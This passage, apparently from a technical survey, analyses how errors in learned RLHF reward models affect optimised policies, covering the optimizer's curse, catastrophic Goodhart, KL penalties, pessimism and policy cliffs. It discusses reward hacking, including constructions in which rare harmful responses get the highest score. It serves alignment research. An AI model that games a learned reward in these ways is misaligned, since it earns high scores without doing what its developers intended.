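The baseline in this test had no penalty, which made it easy to beat. With 800 or 3,200 comparisons, n is below 2d, so the data would be separable under the Gaussian model. A ridge penalty might also have helped, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the gain came from sparsity. The number of weights kept also rose with n, as one would expect if many features each matter a little, although a shrinking λ increases that number regardless.

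When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network and penalised only its last layer, the gain was 0.9% for both Llama-3.2-1B and the smaller Pythia-70M. This figure is the peak of a quadratic curve fitted to accuracy across many penalty strengths, so it reflects a penalty chosen after the results were known.

If the true reward is not sparse, an ℓ1 penalty can increase the estimation error. Suppose each of 10,000 features has a weight of 0.01, and a balanced design supplies 40,000 numerical scores with σ = 1. Without a penalty, each estimated weight has a standard error of 0.005, the total squared error is 0.25, and the estimate misranks about 15% of random pairs. An ℓ1 threshold high enough to remove the largest of 10,000 chance effects is about 0.021, twice the true weight. This threshold sets about 99% of the estimated weights to zero and raises the total squared error to nearly 1.

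A developer who tuned the penalty on held-out pairs would notice the problem and reduce the penalty, but would then lose the faster error rate that sparsity allows. There is also no strong reason to expect the reward to be sparse in the hidden-state coordinates, since rotating them can remove sparsity. When n is below d, a penalty cannot recover the part of a dense reward that lies in the null space of the data.

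### Features that vary in few directions

The helpful structure may lie in the features instead of the weights. Suppose all feature differences lie in one 50-dimensional subspace of a 10,000-dimensional hidden state and vary equally in each direction of that subspace. The minimum-norm formula then applies with 50 in place of d. With 1,000 scores and σ = 1, the expected squared error on new pairs from that subspace is 50/949, or about 0.05, compared with 1.01 for isotropic features.

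Hastie and colleagues analyse a less extreme case in which every feature is a noisy measurement of a few underlying variables that determine the reward. Each extra feature adds information about those variables, so the error can keep falling as d grows past n. A large hidden state may therefore help. A reward model resembles this case to the extent that people's preferences follow the directions in which its features vary most.

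*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for neural networks. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth curved surface inside a space with many more dimensions. The surface's own number of dimensions is called the intrinsic dimension of the data. A network of suitable size can then learn from preferences with an error that depends mostly on the intrinsic dimension and hardly on the number of raw input dimensions.

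The theorem is about estimating how much reward a given policy earns, which is easier than finding the best policy. It requires a smooth reward and assumes that people can always choose a reference option whose reward is known to be zero. The error depends on how far the policy's behaviour differs from the data. Even on a low-dimensional surface, learning a function known only to be smooth generally takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with the surface's intrinsic dimension, so the result helps only when that dimension is small.

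### Choosing which pairs to compare

Developers can also shrink the null space by collecting different comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studied a common way of making pairs. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, an annotator picks the best, and the developers pair it with one of the others. N affects both the margin between responses and how connected the comparisons are.

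The margin is the difference in learned reward between two responses. Pukdee and colleagues calculate it for a simplified version with unlimited data, in which the rejected response is an independent draw from the model. The learned reward ranks all responses correctly, but the margins depend on N, the number of candidates. Each additional candidate adds about log(F(a)/F(b)) to the margin between responses a and b, where F(a) is the share of the model's responses that are no better than a. For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, this is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. A larger margin can withstand a larger estimation error before the ranking flips, but it no longer reflects how strongly people prefer a to b.

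Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the test pairs. It is the smallest possible ratio, for any two permitted reward functions, of their mean squared disagreement on the training pairs to their mean squared disagreement on the test pairs. Connectivity is zero if two permitted reward functions agree on all the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, as in the example with three weights. When connectivity is positive, the error on test pairs is at most the error on the training distribution divided by the connectivity.

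Raising N widens the margins but can reduce connectivity exponentially. As batches grow, their winners come from a smaller group of top responses, so the data contain few comparisons between middling ones. In a synthetic test where the test pairs covered all responses evenly, large N was better with little data, but N = 2 matched or beat it with 8,192 or more pairs. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8.

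Pukdee and colleagues then trained a linear head on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using another reward model as the source of true preferences. Large N again helped when pairs were scarce. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. This time, small N never overtook large N. They suggest that the test pairs may not have covered the responses evenly, which would have made connectivity matter less.

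They also varied the mix of response quality among the candidates. On a safety data set, including more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, and including more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. A wider quality gap between harmful and acceptable responses makes them easier to tell apart. None of these experiments trained a policy on the resulting rewards.

When the rejected response comes from the same batch as the winner, as in the tests with Llama, the label always favours the response with the higher true reward, so the true reward separates the data. Pukdee and colleagues note that without a limit on the reward functions, training would indefinitely widen the gaps between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

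### Missing data and missing features

Collecting more comparisons can fill a null space only if the relevant features are in the model. Suppose that people care about something the features do not record. Belkin and colleagues show that, when the missing features are independent of the recorded ones, they act as additional noise. With d recorded features and n at least d + 2, the expected squared error is

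(‖θ_missing‖² + σ²) · (1 + d/(n − d − 1)) − σ²

As n grows, this error approaches ‖θ_missing‖² and never falls below it. For example, if the model records 100 features, the missing ones account for 0.2 of the squared length of θ, and σ = 1, the error is 0.33 at n = 1,000 and 0.20 at n = 100,000. More data would barely reduce it. In the table's last row, where the model recorded all 10,000 features, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the error from 1.01 to 0.11, and more data would bring it towards zero.

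If a missing feature is correlated with a recorded one, the recorded feature can stand in for it. For example, if longer answers tend to be more thorough, a model that records only length will reward length. Its predictions on similar data will be better than the formula suggests, but they will get worse if a policy learns to write long answers that are not thorough.

### Does finite evaluation make reward hacking inevitable?

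Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that no evaluation with fewer dimensions than the true objective can prevent it. Their model comes from the economics of employment, where workers neglect tasks that their employer cannot measure.

In the model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality. Aspect i has a true value wᵢ. The evaluation covers only some aspects and gives each of those a reward weight rᵢ. A number p between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, instead of the true objective, drives the system's behaviour. The system acts as if each covered aspect had weight p·rᵢ + (1 − p)·wᵢ and each uncovered aspect had weight (1 − p)·wᵢ. The proof shows that uncovered aspects get less effort than they should and that the true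 value falls.

Suppose two aspects have equal value, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only one of them. With r = 1 and p = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for the covered aspect and 0.5 for the other, so the system puts 80% of its effort into the covered aspect. It loses 5% of the value it could have achieved with an equal split, which is the best allocation.

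This conclusion depends on more than the paper's axioms. The distortion arises because the model also gives every uncovered aspect a reward weight of zero. The axiom of finite evaluation requires only that the evaluation return fewer numbers than there are aspects, and Wang and Huang allow it to take any form. A single score equal to the sum of the two aspects satisfies the axiom, and a system that maximises it splits its effort equally between them. A reward head can likewise return one number and still give weight to every feature.

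Wang and Huang anticipate this objection and reply that a single score can guide a system in only one direction, leaving all perpendicular directions uncontrolled. But if the score equals the true objective, small movements in those directions don't change the true objective either, so the lack of control does no harm.

A weaker version of the claim is still true. Weights estimated from limited, noisy data will almost never be exactly proportional to the true ones, so a system that can divide its effort arbitrarily finely will almost always divide it at least slightly wrongly. But the loss may be small. In the square-root example, as long as no weights are negative, the system attains a share of the achievable value equal to the cosine of the angle between the true and effective weights. It loses 0.5% of that value at an angle of 5.7° and 29% at 45°. When a system chooses from a short list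 of responses, a small enough error causes no loss, because the best response still scores highest.

Wang and Huang also claim that the distortion grows without limit as systems gain tools. They argue that interactions between tools multiply faster than evaluators can check them, so the share of aspects covered tends towards zero. But their model can give the opposite result. With p still at 0.5 and every wᵢ and rᵢ set to 1, each uncovered aspect gets 40% of its ideal effort when the evaluation covers half of the aspects. That rises to 97% when it covers 1% of them, because almost all aspects then have the same effective weight. For the distortion to keep growing, evaluators would have to put more reward on each covered aspect as coverage shrinks, which the axioms do not require.

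## How optimisation selects for errors in the learned reward

A reward model can be right on average while overrating some responses and underrating others. The highest-scoring response is then likely to be overrated. Policy training reinforces high-scoring responses, so random errors in the reward model lead to systematic overestimation of the responses the policy learns to produce.

### The optimizer's curse

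Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the chosen option A and the truly best option B. The estimate of A is at least as high as that of B, and the true value of A is no higher than that of B, so

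estimate of A − value of A ≥ estimate of B − value of B

The errors do not affect which option is B, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side's average therefore cannot be negative.

If three options have the same true value and independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options it is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce it, because the best option is then chosen more often. For true values of −1, 0 and 1 and errors with standard deviation 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a mistake in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Errors that the options share also do less damage, since overrating every option by the same amount doesn't change which one is chosen.

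Suppose a reward model scores 100 responses whose true rewards and errors are all independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the sum of a reward and an error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal numbers averages 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Rewards and errors have the same distribution, so on average half of the highest score, about 1.77, is true reward and the other half is error.

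| Number of responses | Predicted reward of the winner | True reward of the winner | True reward of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, which would give a reward of 0. But a developer who judged the result by the same scores would think the gain was twice its real size. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn of the same bias when analysts evaluate a policy with a model fitted to data. Their case study is refugee matching.

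### When the system can choose any direction

A fixed list of responses limits how much the errors can raise the winner's learned reward. Suppose instead that the system can produce any feature vector x of length 1. As in the earlier s√d calculation, the true weights θ have length 1, and the error vector e = θ̂ − θ has length E and is perpendicular to θ. By Pythagoras, θ̂ has length √(1 + E²).

The predicted reward θ̂·x is highest when x points in the same direction as θ̂, so the system chooses x = θ̂/√(1 + E²). This gives

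predicted reward = θ̂·x = √(1 + E²)

true reward = θ·x = θ·(θ + e)/√(1 + E²) = 1/√(1 + E²)

The best possible true reward is 1, which the system would get by choosing x = θ. The table again uses an error of 0.01 in each weight.

| Number of weights d | Length of the error E | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.05 | 0.0995 |

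In the last row, the system expects ten times the best possible reward and gets a tenth of it.

For any action x, the predicted reward minus the true reward is e·x, where e is the error in the learned weights, so the largest overestimate depends on how closely the available actions align with e. Suppose there are K actions of length 1, fixed before anyone collects the data, and each of the d weights has an independent normal error with standard deviation s. Each e·x is then normal with standard deviation s, and by a standard result the expected value of the largest is at most s√(2 ln K). If actions of length 1 can point in any direction, the largest e·x is the length of e, or about s√d. With s = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the expected overestimate is at most 0.03 for a hundred fixed actions and 0.05 for a million, but about 1 for an action pointing along e. The bound for fixed actions reaches 1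 only when there are about 10^2171 of them.

The same quantities limit the regret. The chosen action x̂ has at least as high a predicted reward as the best action x*, so

θ·x* − θ·x̂ ≤ e·x̂ − e·x*

The last term is zero on average because x* is fixed and the errors have mean zero. The expected regret is therefore at most the expected overestimate of the chosen action's reward.

However, a short list protects the system only if some of its actions line up well with θ. In 10,000 dimensions, the true rewards of random actions differ by only about 0.01, which is also the size of the errors. Choosing among a hundred random actions is therefore the same as the 100-response example at one hundredth of the scale, and the chosen action gets 71% of the best available reward, the same share as when every direction is available. If the only two actions are θ and −θ, their true rewards are 1 and −1, and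 errors of 0.01 will almost never reverse the choice, even though the estimated weights are 45° from the true ones.

A language model has too many possible responses for their number to do much to limit how strongly optimisation selects for errors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about K = 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so √(2 ln K) is about 47, compared with a √d of 64 for a reward head with d = 4,096 weights. Any real protection has to come from something else, such as hidden states that don't fill the whole space or training that explores only a small part of it.

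### Low average error and high regret

Maximising a learned reward can give a poor result even when that reward fits the data perfectly. In the earlier example with two exact comparisons and three weights, the true weights are (2, −1, 0.5), but (−1.2, 1, −1.5) also fits both comparisons perfectly. A system that maximises this second reward over all x of length 1 predicts a reward of 2.17 but gets a true reward of −1.92, where the worst possible is −2.29.

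That example relied on a direction that the data never covered. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied data that cover everything, but some things rarely. They measure a reward model's error as its average absolute difference from the true reward over the data distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads only to policies with regret below L.

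Fluri and colleagues show that any distribution that gives every action some probability is safe once the average error ε is small enough. The required ε can be tiny. In a single choice between responses, one with regret L can overtake the best one only if the reward model's errors on the two add up to at least L times the reward range. Each error counts towards the average in proportion to that response's share of the data, so an error on the rarer response adds least. If the rarest response makes up one millionth of the data and L is 0.1, the average error must be below one ten-millionth of the range to rule this out. Their general bound, which also covers sequences of actions, likewise shrinks in proportion to L and to the probability of the rarest action. They show that it is tight to within a factor of √2.

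Their negative result uses this weakness. If a bad policy's actions together make up less than a fraction ε of the data, a reward model can give those actions the highest score and equal the true reward everywhere else. Its average error is below ε, yet the bad policy is optimal for it. For example, if harmful answers in one unusual style make up 0.1% of the data, a reward model can give them the highest score with an average error of about 0.001.

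Collecting different data doesn't always help. If 200 bad policies have no actions in common, their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one has a share of 0.5% or less. With ε = 0.01, every possible data distribution is then unsafe. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot that can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space.

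These theorems concern the worst reward model that meets the error limit, but they don't show that training is likely to produce it. Fluri's summary points out that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how far such failures explain problems seen in practice. The construction also assumes that the reward model can change the score of one rare response without affecting the rest. A linear head can do this only if that response has features that the common ones lack. In high dimensions, rare responses may well have such features, and the data then only weakly constrain the weights on them.

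### Why a penalty on policy change is not enough

A bad enough reward model can lead the policy to rare responses despite the KL penalty. The earlier formula multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so a large enough overestimate of r can outweigh a response's low reference probability.

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response with reward 0 once in a million times, and otherwise gives a good response with reward 1. If the learned reward for the harmful response is 2.84 instead of 0, optimising with β = 0.1 raises that response's probability to 99%. The response is so rare under the reference policy that this mistake adds only 0.0000028 to the average reward error. If the training pairs also come from the reference policy, only about two pairs in a million contain the harmful response, so the average error in the predicted choice probabilities stays below 0.000002,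 however high its learned reward is.

In general, the extra reward needed to promote a response with reference probability p grows only as β·log(1/p), while the response's share of the data shrinks as p, so their product tends to zero as p does. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this result for any fixed positive β. If every prompt has a bad response that is rare enough under the reference policy, comparisons sampled from that policy are unsafe. A separate theorem covers other continuous penalties. They also prove that when the data cover every action and the reward model is accurate enough, the penalised policy does better than the reference policy, unless the reference was already optimal for the penalised objective.

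### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how a KL penalty performs when the errors follow a given distribution instead of the worst possible one. It models the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and finds that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0.

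If the error in the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², errors above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A policy that raises this frequency to once in a hundred increases its average learned reward by about 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Raising the frequency of errors above one million from 10^−12 to 10^−5 also gains about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.00015. By targeting still larger and rarer errors, the policy can achieve the same gain with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the error were standard normal, raising its average by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 200.

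Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy earns an arbitrarily high learned reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference, so a light-tailed true reward hardly changes. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Training will not necessarily find such a policy, because many others also score highly. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the learned reward and the KL divergence both grow without limit, which may still improve the true reward.

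If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. The 100-response example was similar, since half of every additional point in the winning score was true reward. With a heavy-tailed error, very high scores are nearly all error. An error with the 1/t² tail exceeds 10 in one response out of a hundred, while a standard normal true reward does so in about one out of 10^23. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably fails in practice.

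They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were also roughly normal, but the larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences raised the larger model's score from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, but the resulting sequence was extremely improbable. Using it in 1% of responses would add only about 0.02 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.

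The results suggest that the errors in these models are also light-tailed, although the experiment measured scores, not errors. If the hidden states have a maximum length, the reward from a linear head also cannot exceed that length times the length of the weight vector. This bound rules out the extreme case, but not the constructions of Fluri and colleagues, which need only a finite error.

### Penalising uncertain directions

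Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief. In the 100-response example, this means halving each score. The winner's predicted reward becomes 1.77, which equals its true reward, so the disappointment disappears. But the same response still wins, and the regret is unchanged. Multiplying all the reward weights by one positive factor also leaves the best action unchanged, because every θ̂·x is multiplied by that factor. Under a KL penalty, smaller weights keep the policy closer to the reference but do not change which responses score highest.

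A correction changes which response is chosen only if it is larger for some responses than for others. Suppose one response scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and another scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. If true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best estimates are 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6 and 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, so the second response is chosen. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior distribution for this method.

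Pessimism, which does not require a prior, ranks each response x by a lower confidence bound, its estimated reward minus a margin w(x) that reflects the estimate's uncertainty. If the true reward of every response lies within w(x) of its estimate, then each response's true reward is at least its lower bound, and the lower bound of the best response x* is at most 2w(x*) below its true reward. Because the chosen response has the highest lower bound, the regret, meaning the true reward of x* minus that of the chosen response, is at most 2w(x*).

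This guarantee depends only on the uncertainty about the best response. Without pessimism, the regret also depends on the error in the response the system chooses, and searching for high scores favours responses with large errors.

Zhu and colleagues, whose bound on the data-weighted error appeared earlier, prove that on some problems the greedy policy based on maximum likelihood keeps a constant expected regret however many comparisons people make, while the regret of the pessimistic policy falls as 1/√n. For example, suppose responses a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0 and −1. People compare a with b in all but one of n comparisons, and compare b with c once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, c wins its only comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, maximum likelihood raises the estimated reward of c as far as the cap on the weights allows. With b's reward fixed at 0 and the length of the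 weight vector capped at 3, this is about 2.8, well above the estimate for a. The greedy policy then picks c and has a regret of 2, so its expected regret is about 0.54 for any large n. The pessimistic policy picks a, because one comparison gives little information about c and the lower bound on c's reward stays far below zero.

The guarantee of Zhu and colleagues has a coverage condition. Let Σ be the average of z·zᵀ over the data, where z is again a feature difference, and let v be the features of a reference response. The regret of the pessimistic policy is at most of order √(d/n), with the same factor 1/γ as before, multiplied by

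√((x* − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x* − v))

This number is small if the data vary a lot in the direction that separates the best response from the reference. In the example, with b as the reference, it is close to 1 for a and equal to √n for c. Since a is the best response, the bound shrinks as n grows, even though the data hardly cover c. If c were the best response, the √n would cancel the 1/√n in the bound, so more comparisons of a with b would not help, and pessimism could keep rejecting c indefinitely.

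Pessimism also doesn't help when every direction is equally uncertain. In the calculation where the system can choose any x of length 1, all actions then have the same margin, so subtracting it doesn't change which action the system chooses. With balanced data, 10,000 weights and an error of length 1, the pessimistic system still gets 0.707.

### Using unfamiliarity as a measure of uncertainty

A confidence bound is hard to compute for a large neural reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates the uncertainty from how unfamiliar a response looks. It applies this to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one.

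The analysis begins with a linear model in which the true reward depends only on a k-dimensional subspace of the features. The learned reward is correct inside this subspace and can be arbitrarily wrong outside it. The responses are drawn from a normal distribution. If they vary equally in every direction and the true weights have length 1, best-of-N obtains a fraction 1/√(1 + E²) of the best reward available among the N responses, where E is the length of the error outside the subspace. For E = 0.1, 1 and 10, this fraction is 99.5%, 70.7% and 9.95%, the same as in the calculation with unrestricted directions.

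The linear model does not explain why accuracy eventually fell as N increased in Yu and colleagues' experiments. In the model, regret grows with N, but so does the true reward, because it is a fixed fraction of a maximum that increases with N. The drop in accuracy must come from something the model leaves out, such as errors with heavier tails or errors that are larger for high-scoring responses.

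With a suitable penalty for the part of a response outside the subspace, the regret has a limit that does not depend on N. Pessimism therefore outperforms plain best-of-N once N is large enough, but the N required can be impractically large. The limit is roughly E times the average length of the outside part. With E = 1 and 10,000 outside directions, it is about 100, while plain best-of-N with 512 responses has a regret of only about 0.9. At that N, the penalty would slightly reduce the reward obtained, from about 71% of the best available to about 63%, because nearly all responses have an outside part of length close to 100 and the penalty mostly adds noise to the ranking. Such a penalty is useful when most responses are ordinary and a few are very strange.

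Yu and colleagues measure how strange a response is by training a second, smaller network on ordinary language model responses to predict a hidden state of the reward model. The squared prediction error is the penalty. In the linear case, they prove that this error measures the distance from the subspace when the network has enough outputs. Training leaves the predictor's random initial weights unchanged in directions in which the data never vary. The same happens in a randomly initialised reward head, but here the leftover randomness helps identify strange responses.

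In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 responses to each question, and accuracy was the percentage of selected responses with the correct answer. The predictor trained only on responses to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
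|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline in accuracy at large N. Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy. Both gains are relative and use the penalised method's peak accuracy. At N = 512, the penalised method's accuracy is 9.6 percentage points higher than the reward model's, a relative gain of 13%.

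On the two harder tests, the penalty works better without the reward model. Part of the benefit may therefore come from choosing typical responses, whether or not the reward model would have overrated the others. In one example, the reward model ranked a response first out of 1,000 even though it was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalised score ranked it 996th. Typical responses to GSM8K questions follow the required format, so the method may succeed partly by selecting answers in that format.

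Training the second network to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden state lowered the best accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9%. Larger predictors fitted the hidden states more closely but made the selected responses worse, apparently because they also predicted the hidden states of unfamiliar responses well. All the tests used questions with checkable answers, and none involved training a policy on the penalised reward.

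### Errors that do no harm

So far, each error has either lowered the true reward or made no difference. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that this picture is incomplete when a policy learns gradually. They study policy gradient, the usual family of training methods, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. In the simplest case, where no two outputs share features, the logit of output y (its unnormalised log-probability) changes at the rate

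π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Both factors make some errors harmless. An output that scores below the current average becomes less likely anyway, so it usually matters little whether its score is slightly or far too low, unless it is actually the best output. The score of an output that the policy almost never produces also has little influence on training.

The second point seems to contradict Fluri and colleagues, whose bad policies rely on rare responses. The difference lies in how long the policy trains. Fluri and colleagues consider the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare outputs change the policy by at most ε up to a training time T, provided that those outputs start with a total probability of at most

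2ε / (Δ·exp(10B²T))

ε measures the change in the policy's probabilities, Δ is the largest error, and B is the largest length of a feature vector. For ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the limit is about 5 × 10^-7 at T = 1 and about 4 × 10^-46 at T = 10. The guarantee therefore covers only short training. A longer run, or a method that searches for high-scoring responses, can reach an overrated response that the reference policy almost never gives.

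Errors can also help training. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula, the logit of the mediocre output rises at a rate of 0.37 and that of the best output at 0.014, about 26 times more slowly. The policy may then settle on the mediocre output, where the average reward is close to 0.8 and progress almost stops. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre output −1, its logit falls slightly at first and only the best output's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that such a mistake can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

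The same mechanism produces a less obvious harmful error, in which the reward model gives a mediocre score to a poor but common output. This can delay training for a long time, even though the best output still has the highest score and no reward hacking occurs.

Some errors therefore do not lower the true reward during training, but this does not show that estimation error is helpful in general. A random error is as likely to raise the score of a mediocre output as to lower it, and whether a given error helps depends on the policy's initial probabilities. The beneficial errors in the theorem change only how fast the policy reaches the best output. The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and policies whose logits are linear in fixed features.

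In an experiment with deliberately chosen rewards, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model earned half a point for each instruction, it sometimes learned only the easier one, while a reward given only for following both enabled it to learn both. This happened when the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other. When it initially followed both about equally often, either reward usually worked. In some other cases, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

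They then tested whether the classification helps developers choose a reward model. The usual measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of test examples in which the preferred response scores highest. Their harm-aware version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the source of true rewards. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, so errors on such responses are probably not the main reason ranking accuracy predicts the gain poorly.

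## When a small change in reward changes the best policy

A small change in the reward can completely change what a system does while barely reducing its value, the total true reward it earns. Suppose a system chooses between two actions with true rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. If an error adds 0.02 to the second reward, the system switches to the second action every time, but it loses only 0.01 of true reward per choice.

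*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives another example, in which an agent on a line receives a reward of c·x at position x. It should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative. The best policy stays the same when c changes from 0.5 to 0.4 but reverses when c changes from 0.01 to −0.01. If the line runs from −1 to 1, an agent that goes the wrong way when c is 0.01 or −0.01 loses at most 0.02 in reward per step.

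A collapse in value therefore needs a different explanation from a jump in behaviour.

### Values change gradually

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyses how the best policy for a series of decisions depends on the reward. At each step, a system in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

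Changing each reward by at most ε changes each optimal value by at most ε/(1 − γ), which Xu presents as a standard result. For a fixed policy, each step's reward changes by at most ε, and the discounted changes add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). The optimal value is the highest total among all policies, so it cannot change by more than the largest change in any one policy's total. The same limit applies to Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

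### Why the best action can jump

In each state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value. Suppose a₁ and a₂ both have the highest Q-value in state s, and the policy picks a₁. Xu constructs an arbitrarily small change in the reward that makes a₂ the only best action.

The construction starts from the Q-values. It raises Q(s, a₂) by ε and leaves the others alone, then works back to the reward that would produce these values:

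r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average over next states s′ of the highest Q-value in s′)

If a₂ does not lead back to s, its reward rises by ε. Any action that leads to s now leads to a state worth ε more, so its reward must fall by γε to keep its Q-value the same. No reward has changed by more than ε, yet an optimal policy must now pick a₂, however small ε is. (Xu's proof uses the looser limit (1 + γ)ε.) The map from rewards to optimal policies is therefore discontinuous at a tie.

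Choosing at random among tied actions does not remove the jump. If a policy divides its probability evenly among m tied actions, the same construction moves a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability to one of them, or 90% when ten actions are tied.

A small enough reward change can remove actions from the set of best ones, but it cannot add one that was clearly worse. If the best action in every state leads the others by at least Δ in Q-value, changing each reward by less than (1 − γ)Δ/2 cannot alter the best policy, because each Q-value moves by less than Δ/2. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.0005, so when decisions have long-term effects, even a clear lead may not prevent a small reward change from altering the policy.

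When actions vary continuously, like a steering angle, the best action can change gradually as the reward changes. Xu proves that this happens if the best action is unique for every nearby reward. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that the loss then depends on how sharply the value falls as the action moves away from the best one, and on how smoothly the error varies. Suppose steering angle a has value −a², and the learned value contains an error of 0.02a. The angle with the highest learned value is 0.01 instead of 0, and the loss is only 0.0001. Halving the error would divide the loss by four. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so its single best choice either stays the same or switches to a different token.

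### The most that a uniformly small error can cost

Suppose the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the learned one. Write V(π) for a policy's total true reward and V̂(π) for its total learned reward. The regret is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The first and last brackets each compare the two rewards for one fixed policy, so neither exceeds ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest total learned reward. Therefore

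regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, so the regret is at most 2% of that. A discount factor closer to 1 raises the regret bound and the largest possible total in the same proportion.

This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the system repeatedly chooses between two actions with true rewards of 0.02 and 0, and the learned reward is 0.01 for both. It may then pick the worse action at every step, and its regret would be exactly 2ε/(1 − γ).

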